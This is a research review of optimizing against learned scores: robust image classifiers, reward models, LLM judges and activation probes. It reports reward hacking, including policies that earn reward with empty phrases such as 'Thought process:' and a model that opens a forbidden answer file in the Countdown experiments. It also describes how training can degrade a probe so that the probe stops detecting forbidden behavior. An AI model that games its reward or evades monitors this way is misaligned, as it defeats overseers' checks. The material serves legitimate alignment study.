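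Most samples looked like noise, even those from robust networks. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced nothing recognizable for any class. Recognizable horses, dogs and deer appeared only in the lowest-dimensional regions of the most robust networks, where participation ratios were about 80 to 300.

### What a dimension estimate leaves open

The noise samples are solid evidence that a simple search can push an ordinary classifier, or CLIP, to a very high score without producing anything a person would recognize. The further claims, that there are "exponentially many" such images and that they explain adversarial examples, depend on what the dimension estimates mean.

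A participation ratio does not measure how much of image space a set of images fills. A tiny ball around a single cat photograph spans all 3,072 directions and so has a ratio of 3,072, yet it fills almost none of the space. Ten classes also cannot each fill most of the space, because no image can have a probability above 0.9 for two of them.

The search starts from random noise, which has a participation ratio close to 3,072. If a few small steps carry the noise past the threshold, the samples are still mostly the original noise and keep its dimension. A high ratio is then largely another sign that the search was short, so the two predictions that Salvatore and colleagues confirmed are not independent.

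The fixed threshold is also stricter for some networks than for others. When an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labels a photograph correctly, it often gives that label a probability of 95% or more, but a robust one typically gives 60% to 70%. A probability of 0.9 is therefore extreme for a robust network, which may account for some of the longer distances and lower dimensions.

For people, Salvatore and colleagues measured a collection of photographs, which is a much smaller set than all the images people would recognize. Someone who sees a cat in a photograph still sees it after a little random noise is added to every pixel, so the full set also extends in all 3,072 directions. Its participation ratio depends on which images one samples. If photographs have a ratio of 10 and each number varies with a standard deviation of 0.25, adding independent noise of the same size raises the ratio to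 about 40. That is still far below 3,060, but the gap between people and the most robust networks, whose ratio is about 250, is less certain than it appears in the table.

In an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) found the opposite trend for a different kind of robustness. They confined each search to a random flat slice through image space and recorded how many dimensions the slice needed before the search could reach a probability of 50%. If a slice of 50 dimensions is enough, the region's effective dimension is about 3,072 − 50. Regions for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks had effective dimensions above 3,000. The dimension was higher for networks that were more robust to random noise and to 15 common kinds of image corruption, and for networks with more training data or wider layers. Averaging several networks was the only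 change that both improved accuracy and lowered the dimension.

The two results can both be true because they rely on methods that measure different aspects of a region's shape. Fort and colleagues compared networks by their resistance to random damage, while Salvatore and colleagues compared them by their resistance to attacks. Together, the results show that a lower dimension does not always mean a better network. None of the 18 networks was trained to have a low-dimensional region, so nobody yet knows whether reducing the dimension would make a network more robust or whether adversarial training produces both the lower dimension and the robustness.

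The second measure of dimension is particularly uncertain. Its estimates were still rising at a million samples. The paper reports an average of about 150 for the most robust networks, but values above 2,000 for some individual classes.

### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

A designer could try to rule out noise by restricting the search to realistic images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this restriction in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four ImageNet classifiers with robust accuracies of 42% to 62% and searched for images that two of them would label differently, both with high confidence. For example, one might label an image "lion" and the other "race car".

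The search adjusted 130 numbers that control the image generator BigGAN, rather than adjusting pixels directly. Every candidate was therefore an image BigGAN could generate. The search produced 1,008 images, three for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered class pairs. All contained object-like forms, some easy to recognize and others hard to describe. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image.

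The four classifiers matched a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of the other nine people matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the classifiers matched that answer 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

The average over the four classifiers had to be 50%, because the two classifiers in each comparison always gave opposite answers and each human choice matched exactly one of them. Reznik and colleagues point out that an individual classifier could still have done well. In a simulation where one classifier's predictions determined the human choices, that classifier agreed with 85.5% to 87.9% of them. The experiment therefore shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

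Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, give a fairer measure of the general gap. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average. People agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, and the classifiers agreed with each other only 67.2%. Among these 17, higher robust accuracy was not associated with better agreement.

Together, the two results suggest that many of the errors are specific to individual classifiers and that a smaller share is common to all of them. This matters for an objective because the optimizer searches against the network that supplies the score. Testing that network on images found with another one would miss most of its errors.

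The study included no ordinary classifiers, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought these networks closer to people. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work by Golan and colleagues on smaller images, in which people tended to side with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. The search also looked specifically for disagreements, so an optimizer that raises a single classifier's score might find such images less often.

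### Human and monkey responses to robust networks

Other experiments come closer to that case, with more favorable results. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs to change a network's answer, then showed them for a fifth of a second to people who had to choose one of nine animal categories. The ℓ2 norm of the alteration was at most 30, or about 20 of 255 brightness levels per color value in the image if spread evenly.

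Image alterations made with a robust network changed about 90% of people's answers, while those made with an ordinary network had almost no effect. When the alterations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, with the same limit on the size of the change, had no effect.

The robust network was trained against perturbations with a norm of only 3, a tenth of the distance the search went, so its score kept some of its meaning well beyond the range covered in training. In many cases, people were probably not making a mistake, because an image that looks like a dog to most viewers has in effect become a picture of a dog. A dog score meant for optimization should be high for such an image.

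People still missed the target category 40% of the time, even though having only nine answers to choose from made the task easier. When the search started from pure noise, people chose the target category 70% of the time, but Gaziv and colleagues note that the images for some categories were often unconvincing.

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison with a monkey's brain. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that recognizes objects. Before any fitting to the attacks, an adversarially trained network best predicted these sites. They used this network to design small perturbations, measured the responses, refitted the network and repeated this over six days.

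Relative to their normal range of responses, the sites in the monkey's brain were about ten times less sensitive to perturbations than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in robust networks. The true gap between the brain and the robust networks may be larger, because the attacks on the brain relied on an imperfect model of it, while those on the networks used exact gradients.

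Guo and colleagues also took images from categories that a site barely responded to and searched for changes that would excite it. Changes with a norm of 10 raised the sites' average response to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for photographs from the categories the sites responded to most strongly. The altered images usually didn't resemble those categories. A single site in a monkey's brain would thus make a poor objective too, although the monkey's judgment draws on many sites.

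Reznik and colleagues see no contradiction between such findings and their own, since a robust network can share many of people's sensitivities and still have different category boundaries. They cite Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, who studied images that a network represents in the same way as a natural one. People's ability to recognize these images closely tracked that of other networks, so when people couldn't recognize an image, its equivalence to the natural one was largely peculiar to the network it was made for.

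### Whether people are robust

Comparing networks with people assumes that people are hard to fool. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption with 38 people who saw each image for about 65 milliseconds. They designed perturbations to fool ten networks at once, with the networks' inputs blurred to imitate the eye. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 out of 255, which is enough to notice.

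The perturbations lowered people's accuracy more than the same perturbations flipped upside down, which would degrade the image about as much. They also biased people's choices when neither option was correct. When shown an airplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and forced to choose between "cat" and "dog", people chose "dog" more often than chance. With unlimited time, however, people generally still saw the original object.

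Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that, in an experiment with brief exposures, the perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped versions. The experiment appears to use the same 38 people. With cats and dogs and no time limit, the error rate still rose from 8.9% to 13.5%, perhaps partly because such large changes hide important details.

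The next experiments used much smaller perturbations and gave people unlimited time to look. For example, a person might see two copies of a picture of an omelet, one altered toward "cat" and the other toward "truck", and have to say which looked more like a cat. With changes of at most 2 levels in 255, people's choices matched the networks' 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The average over changes of 2 to 16 levels was 55% to 57%. The effect is tiny but real, since it appeared in several experiments with nearly 400 people each. When people only had to name the object in a single altered image, they made few errors even at 16 levels.

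A network given the same choice with changes of 2 levels picked the favored copy 85.3% of the time. This network wasn't used to design the perturbations, so it faced the same kind of indirect attack as the people did. The people's advantage therefore can't be explained just by the fact that nobody can compute gradients through a human brain. But nobody has attacked an individual person's vision as directly as researchers attack a network, so we don't know how people would fare against such an attack.

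## Reward models as objectives

Human judgment may be hard to fool, but it is expensive to collect. This makes it hard to notice when a reward model stops matching human judgment, because someone would have to collect new judgments at every stage of optimization.

### A large model in place of people

In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion weights, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They collected 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model and labeled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

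The gold score rose at first and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting gold score to zero. Two formulas then fit the curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how useful the proxy is at first, and β reflects how quickly that usefulness declines. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results well up to n = 60,000.

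Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The slope of the curve, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β) = 2. The peak is at 4 nats, or roughly the best of 150 answers, and the gain there is α²/(4β), or one standard deviation of the gold score. At 16 nats the gain is back to zero. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is βd. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, the peak is at 20 nats, with a gain of 0.9.

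In the real experiments, too, reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the answers, and also to make them worse. A safe amount of KL divergence for one method therefore can't be used to set a limit for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than against KL divergence.

The gold model also makes mistakes. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy ranked "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of debris, with a gold score of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The experiment treats gold scores as correct, so it doesn't detect such errors. The gold model and the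 proxies also share a design, so they may share errors that people would notice, and real overoptimization could begin earlier than these curves suggest.

The decline can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

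### What a larger reward model or more data changes

Later papers interpret these curves differently. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, take them to mean that larger reward models delay the decline but don't prevent it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) counts Gao and colleagues among those who attribute failures to too little data or too small a model.

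The original results partly support both readings. With the data held fixed, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, and for reinforcement learning α hardly changed. Even a small drop in β has a large effect. In the example above, lowering it from 0.2 to 0.17 moves the reinforcement learning peak from 20 nats to about 49 and raises the gain from 0.9 to 1.2. But the formula has a peak for any β above zero, so a larger proxy only delays the peak.

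Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, they all improved with more comparisons, and larger proxies generally improved faster. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but training on 8,000 different ones helped substantially. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

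In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold reward model with 70 billion weights, proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling reached at any n up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. This peak score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

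Their theory explains why. If true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no method that learns from M comparisons and stays within K nats of the starting model can gain more, on average, than

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so on average at most 2pM of them are relevant, and the best of that many random draws improves very slowly as the number grows. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further optimization has nothing left to learn from the data and may start to exploit the proxy's errors.

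The returns to data are therefore small. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons produced an improvement that, by the fitted formula, would take about 1.2 billion comparisons to repeat. A plain logarithm fits the smallest proxy almost as well and gives an estimate of 150 million. Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so part of the benefit may come from more varied prompts.

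### Process reward models under three levels of pressure

Mathematics problems don't require a gold model when a computer can check the final answer. Tiwari and colleagues used such checks to test process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution. They tested two Skywork models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 7 billion.

At the first level of pressure, they changed questions and solutions without searching for failures. When GPT-4o reworded, lengthened or shortened solutions, the two larger models' average scores changed by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real errors had uneven effects. Changing the numbers in the question so that the solution no longer fit lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.85 on average, but the Skywork model's by only 0.45. Pairing a solution with a completely different question lowered their scores by only 0.32 and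 0.20, respectively.

At the second level, an optimizer searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions. With the small Skywork model, it raised the average from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same tokens raised the average for eight new solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's average for new solutions rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and the Qwen model's fell. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the Qwen model resists this attack. However, the tokens found for the Qwen model lowered its average even for the original eight solutions, from 0.66 to 0.44, so the search may have been poor.

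Results from the third level, reinforcement learning, support that suspicion. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on competition problems, using a process reward model's score as the reward. With the Qwen model as the reward model, the policy reached a perfect score within 100 training steps, with 0% accuracy. It answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen model detects the first wrong step, and a sentence without mathematics has none. With the small Skywork model, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

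To find out what the second policy had learned, the researchers reworded its solutions to new problems. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the untrained policy, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but it wasn't accompanied by an increase in correct answers either.

The low accuracy is partly due to the choice of problems, which came from AIME, a difficult American competition for high-school students. The policy had only 1.5 billion weights and rarely produced a correct solution that training could reinforce. A stronger policy might have improved for a while before it learned the shortcuts.

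### Rankings that flip when the wording changes

Rewording had little effect on process reward models when nobody searched for harmful wordings, but with a search it can have a much larger effect on ordinary reward models, which score whole answers. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, researchers started with pairs of answers that a reward model ranked correctly. They located the five positions in each answer that most influenced the score, had GPT-4o reword the text there without changing its meaning, and repeated this until the ranking flipped, up to 15 times. For one of the models they tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Zhang and colleagues fooled with gibberish, the search flipped 41% of correct rankings on a test of harmlessness and 63% on a test of truthfulness.

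In a second test, they added a warning to the better answer and a sentence such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse one. This flipped 36% of the rankings on harmlessness and 85% on truthfulness. These figures are harder to interpret, because a warning that an answer may be misleading is a reason to rate the answer lower. The paraphrases are clearer evidence, although they don't show how often an ordinary rewording would flip a ranking.

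The researchers traced the reversals with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a layer's activations using a few active features from a large set. The altered answers strongly activated some features that were rarely active in the originals. On the harmlessness test, a small classifier using these features distinguished paraphrased pairs from original ones with 95% accuracy, compared with 51% for one using the raw activations. The feature-based classifier's accuracy dropped to 72.5% when Claude did the paraphrasing instead of GPT-4o, so it had partly learned to recognize GPT-4o's style.

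A correction to the score, learned from the same features, restored 81% of the harmlessness rankings flipped by the added sentences, but only 20.5% of those flipped by paraphrasing. Paraphrases are harder to correct because they spread their effect over many small changes in wording.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Developers also use general language models as judges, often to check whether an answer agrees with a reference solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a weakness in this method when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens (for example, "Solution" or "Thought process:"), but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them correct.

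They then tried ten such strings on many judges. On a set of questions from various subjects, the same Qwen judge accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67% of the time, GPT-4o 29% and Claude 4 0.5%. LLaMA3-70B accepted a single blank space 77% of the time.

The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) attributes this to judges solving the question themselves instead of assessing the answer they are given. Zhao and colleagues also found that larger judges were often more vulnerable and that leaving the question out of the judge's instructions helped considerably, which would fit this explanation.

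They also trained new judges on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 opening sentences labeled as wrong answers. These judges accepted almost none of the ten strings, even though the strings weren't in the training data, and still agreed closely with human graders. Some other recent judges also accept known strings much less often. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 kinds of empty answer and found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one.

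Blocking known strings doesn't remove the underlying weakness. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes an automatic search that found other short strings, which fooled six open judges more often than the original ten did. In four training runs, Lyu and colleagues used a fixed rule to reject one kind of empty answer, and each time the policy exploited another kind.

### Five kinds of error

The errors found so far range from habits that often accompany good answers to text that isn't language at all.

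| Error | What earns an undeserved score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Writing more than the question needs | Very long answers from optimized policies, which Gao and colleagues saw in other experiments |
| Style | Fluent phrasing around faulty reasoning | 43% of the gain against the small Skywork model |
| Flattery | Agreeing with the user, or praising the answer itself | An added sentence calling the answer helpful and safe |
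| Empty phrases | Announcing a solution without giving one | "Thought process:" |
| Non-language | Symbols, blanks or strings found by a search | A blank space, or the gibberish of Zhang and colleagues |

A simple rule can catch a blank space once someone knows to look for it. It is harder to write a rule for length and style, because longer and more fluent answers often are better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that correcting for length during training did not stop overoptimization and might make it worse.

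### Accuracy on pairs and behavior under optimization

Developers usually compare reward models on benchmarks such as RewardBench 2, which mostly sets one good answer against three worse ones. These benchmarks count a ranking as correct whether the good answer leads by 0.1 points or by 10, but an optimizer responds to the size of the score. They also rarely include degenerate answers such as a blank space. Nor can they account for which policy will later train on the score, which matters because a flaw does harm only if that policy produces outputs that trigger it.

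Lyu and colleagues measured this last factor. Before training, they recorded how often a policy produced each kind of empty answer and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the 256 responses in each training step to get the "exposure", the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. If 4% of responses are "Thought process:" and the judge accepts 60% of them, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.6, or about 6.1.

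Policies exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw they exploited always had the highest exposure, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of the 12. Exposure scored 0.97 at separating exploited flaws from unexploited ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's ordinary accuracy scored 0.38, which is worse than chance, though this figure rests on only four judges. In the most direct comparison, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, and a judge with 93.3% accuracy in one of three.

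A reward model that predicts preferences more accurately can still be less robust to paraphrasing or produce worse policies. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 87% on RewardBench 2, and a model deliberately trained on corrupted data scores 42%. Yet paraphrasing flipped 41% of the Skywork model's correct harmlessness rankings and only 31% of the corrupted model's. Tamber and colleagues hardened a reward model against attacks so strongly that it became worse at predicting ordinary preferences, but policies trained with it were still better than those trained with the original.

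Gao and colleagues, however, suspected that two proxy reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data. They found weak support for this when they used each proxy to pick the best of 1,000 responses. All their proxies had the same design and learned from the same gold model, so accuracy may be a reasonable guide to robustness among reward models built alike, but a poor one among models trained differently.

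### Useful training, and where failures begin

Reward models with these flaws still improve language models in practice. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. Another language model preferred the trained version's answers in 55.5% of comparisons and the original's in 39.2%. Simple edits had fooled a smaller reward model of the same kind 93% of the time, so a reward model can be fooled by almost every deliberate attack and still be useful for moderate training. However, the language model that judged the answers may have shared some of the reward model's errors.

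*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) trained an image-and-text model for 1,000 steps without a KL penalty, using a checklist of criteria for each question. The model's average over 15 benchmarks rose from 73.5 to 78.2. The study's judge was 95% accurate on ordinary responses but passed 18% of those written to deceive it. The result was good partly because fixed programs, rather than the judge's assessment, checked about 60% of the criteria in the judge's training data, and partly because the researchers reported whichever saved version of the model did best on those same benchmarks.

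Failures don't begin at a fixed number of nats. In reinforcement learning, the starting point depends heavily on how often the policy already produces something the scorer overrates. Lyu and colleagues' policy almost never gave empty answers on its own. In one run of 76,800 responses against a vulnerable judge, it gave five, and no exploitation followed. They therefore had to mix empty answers into the policy's earlier training to study the problem. Exploitation then began after a pattern had earned between 234 and 804 undeserved rewards. With an exposure of 6.1, that takes at most 40 to 130 steps, and usually fewer, because the pattern spreads as training rewards it. No pattern with an exposure below 1.9 took hold in the main runs.

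Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy solved about 17% of the time. The training method compares each response with others to the same problem. When correct answers are rare, an empty answer that the judge accepts is often the only one rewarded, and its effect on the policy update is about 2.6 times as large as it would be on easy problems. The competition problems that Tiwari and colleagues used were even harder for their policy, which may be why it stopped doing mathematics in fewer than 100 steps.

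## Probes and internal features as objectives

Reward models and judges score the text of an answer. A score can also come from a language model's activations, which may contain information that its answers do not. A large model may already represent concepts such as factuality, in which case a simple probe could supply a reward. But training on that reward can also change the activations that the probe measures.

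### The case for a simple reader

A reward model with billions of weights is often underspecified, since many rules fit the same comparisons. Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire argue that probes avoid much of this problem because the model has already learned the concept, and locating it takes fewer labels than learning it. A linear probe also has few parameters, which limits its ability to learn a wrong rule. In Llama 3 8B, for example, each layer outputs 4,096 numbers per token, so the probe has only 4,097 parameters, one weight per number and an offset. Some proposals for safe AI go further and would use a concept in an agent's world model as the agent's goal.

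In one test, the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT wrote up to 256 corrections of each doubtful claim, and the best one was selected using either probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. Corrections selected with probes resolved the error nearly 15 percentage points more often, which suggests that Gemma's activations contained information missing from its ratings. But only the probes had been trained for this task, using labeled corrections.

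A linear probe can learn the wrong rule even though it has few parameters. Unless the examples happen to be affinely dependent, a probe on 4,096 numbers can fit any labels, even random ones, for up to 4,097 examples. With only a few hundred examples, many different probes fit equally well. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that truth probes could fail even on negation. Such probes may read a feature that only correlated with truth in their training data. For instance, a probe that responded to words that usually occur together might rate "Paris is not in France" as true.

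### Probes on unfamiliar data

Many probes become unreliable on new data even when nobody optimizes against them. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answers were correct. They scored each probe by discarding the answers it rated least likely to be correct and checking how good the remaining ones were. A score of 1 means the probe ranked the answers in the best possible order, and 0 means it did no better than chance. The table shows the results for a simple probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the most robust probes they tested.

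| Probe's training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| A mix of other datasets, some for the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset for the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

On short answers, the probability Llama assigned to its own answer scored 0.57 without any training, which beat the probe everywhere except on the probe's own dataset. On long answers, this probability was useless, and so were most probes trained on other datasets. The probe's decline outside its own dataset is partly due to the automatic measure of correctness. When a language model judged the short answers instead, the probe's score fell only from 0.68 on its own dataset to 0.45 when it was trained on one different task.

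New probes trained on each dataset could still work well on it, so the activations still contained the information, but in a form the old probes couldn't detect. If a developer trained a probe on short trivia answers and used it to reward long reports, its scores could be close to random before optimization began.

Results are better for some narrower changes. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes a probe that detects when a model has wrongly linked items in its prompt. The researchers fitted the probe once, then changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering material. After each change, the probe still outperformed the model's own confidence on all six models tested, and on five when two changes were combined.

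Some probes fail because of how they combine their readings, which a better design can fix. If a probe averages its readings over 10,000 tokens, a harmful passage of 20 tokens barely affects the result. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that use the highest readings instead. These performed better on long prompts, even though they were trained only on short ones. However, none of the paper's techniques greatly reduced the success of attackers who adapted to the probe.

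### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad and colleagues used probes to train Gemma to correct its own false claims. They collected answers to about 20,000 questions that call for long factual replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, labeled the claims. One probe learned to find the claims in an answer, and another to estimate whether each claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim as likely false, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it in a separate exchange. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, then graded the result.

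The grading probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new text, so the model in training could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its own activations. The researchers also multiplied the probe's score by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic, so illegible text would earn little even if the probe scored it highly.

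The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. This figure has three parts:

- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 points came from resolving the false claims themselves.

The 58% also depends on choosing the best of 32 proposed corrections, although using only one lowered the figure just slightly.

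Someone who uses the trained model on its own gets only the 10 points. Training contributed more than that to the total because it also improved the corrections. But the original Gemma achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same probes to detect false claims and its own corrections inserted, so about half of the headline result was possible without training Gemma.

The improvement doesn't seem to come from vaguer answers. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. With corrections, it made 59.1, and this drop may explain a small part of the reduction. Most standard benchmark scores hardly changed, though MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini both labeled the probes' training data and judged the final answers, so the evaluation could repeat errors in the labels, although the researchers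 also audited the labels by hand.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,000, about 90 times as much. This comparison leaves out the cost of the Gemini labels used to train the probes.

The grading probes also kept working on the model they had been used to train. When they chose among 32 corrections, reading the trained model's activations instead of the original's made almost no difference. But training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimization might teach the model to exploit the probes.

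### Two ways to lower a reading

A second group at Goodfire studied what happens to the probe itself. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, call their method Mechanistic Shaping. It looks for weights θ that

minimize R(θ) subject to ω(θ) ≤ ε,

where R is the loss on the ordinary task, ω measures how far the model violates a rule about some concept, and ε is the violation the developers will tolerate. In practice they minimize R(θ) + λω(θ), and a larger λ makes the rule count for more.

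A rule can restrict how much a concept appears in a model's outputs or activations (expression) or how much it affects a decision (reliance). A program that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender, but its score shouldn't change if only the gender changes. By contrast, a model that refuses a harmful request has to rely on recognizing harm without expressing harm in its answer.

For expression, the cost is the average reading c(y, θ) over the texts y that the model writes. If the probe reads the activations of the model in training, the gradient of this cost has two terms:

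∇E[c] = E[c(y, θ) · ∇log π(y)] + E[∇c(y, θ)],

where π(y) is the probability that the model writes y. The first term makes texts with high readings less likely. The second lowers the reading of a text that stays exactly the same, by changing the activations. A model could thus go on writing harmful answers while the probe reports less and less harm.

Developers can remove the second term by treating each reading as a fixed number, as reinforcement learning normally does with rewards. The activations may still drift as the weights change, but training no longer pushes them directly toward a lower reading. Taking the reading from a frozen copy of the model prevents this drift too.

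Fel and colleagues compared these options on Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target, and the exact number was in a file that the model was told not to open. Within ten updates of ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen3.5-9B went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it in 100%, and honest solutions fell to zero. Discarding the attempts that cheated prevented this in only one of three runs.

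The researchers then subtracted a penalty from the reward, based on the highest reading for forbidden behavior anywhere in the attempt. Cheating nearly disappeared, and honest solutions reached 96% to 98%. But the task made honesty unusually easy because the target was always the lowest number in the range. A model that learned this pattern could earn full reward without opening the file.

All versions of the penalty changed the behavior, but they affected the original probe differently. When gradients passed through the score, the probe's accuracy at recognizing forbidden actions fell from 98% to 57% after 150 updates. In the other versions it stayed between 87% and 90%. A newly trained linear probe reached 97% to 98% in every case, so the activations still distinguished forbidden actions from permitted ones.

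The change in behavior carried over to chess puzzles that offered a similar forbidden file. The untrained model opened the file in 30% of attempts and solved 26% honestly. After training on Countdown with the penalty, models opened it in at most 0.4% of attempts. They solved 48% to 60% honestly if the penalty had used their own activations, and 71% if it had used the activations of a separate frozen model.

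### Sycophancy with no visible source in the data

Reliance penalties can help when inspecting the training examples doesn't reveal the source of an unwanted behavior. For example, the language model OLMo 3 becomes more sycophantic when it trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Sycophancy here is measured by how often the model abandons its answer to a factual question after a user disputes it. But a language model that reviewed the training pairs found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of them, and more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones. Removing 30,000 suspect pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly.

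A likely explanation is that most preferred answers came from a large model and most rejected ones from a small model. The large model is more than ten times as sycophantic, so OLMo may learn the general difference between the models even though few individual answers show it.

Fel and colleagues estimated a direction for sycophancy in the activations. Let a be an answer's position along this direction, and let s be the margin by which the model favors the preferred answer over the rejected one. They penalized the square of

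a · ∂s/∂a,

which estimates how much of the margin comes from the sycophancy direction. With this penalty, the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 stayed about as sycophantic as before the preference training, while its average on six benchmarks rose almost as much as without the penalty. The method also worked on OLMo models with 13 and 32 billion weights. Several other reliance penalties failed, so the result depends on the exact formula.

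The original direction became slightly worse at detecting sycophancy. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a sycophantic example above a non-sycophantic one, fell from 0.981 to 0.931. A newly trained linear probe still separated the two kinds of examples perfectly.

### Where the unwanted concept goes

The penalty is zero if ∂s/∂a is zero, meaning the model no longer uses the concept. But it is also zero if a is always zero, meaning the layer no longer represents the concept along that direction. In experiments mainly on image classifiers trained on birds, Fel and colleagues found three ways a concept can escape its original probe. Every waterbird in the training set appeared over water and every landbird over land, so a classifier could label the training images correctly using only the background.

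The first possibility is that the concept moves to a different direction. Penalizing one fixed direction for the background led the network to encode the background along another, where a new linear probe can read it. The penalty can track this movement if its direction is updated often enough.

Training can also remove the concept from the layer's activations. Under the penalty used for sycophancy, the network's activations for the same type of bird over land and over water became nearly identical, and even a new nonlinear probe could not distinguish them. This kept the classifier from using the background, but it also kept a monitor at that layer from detecting it.

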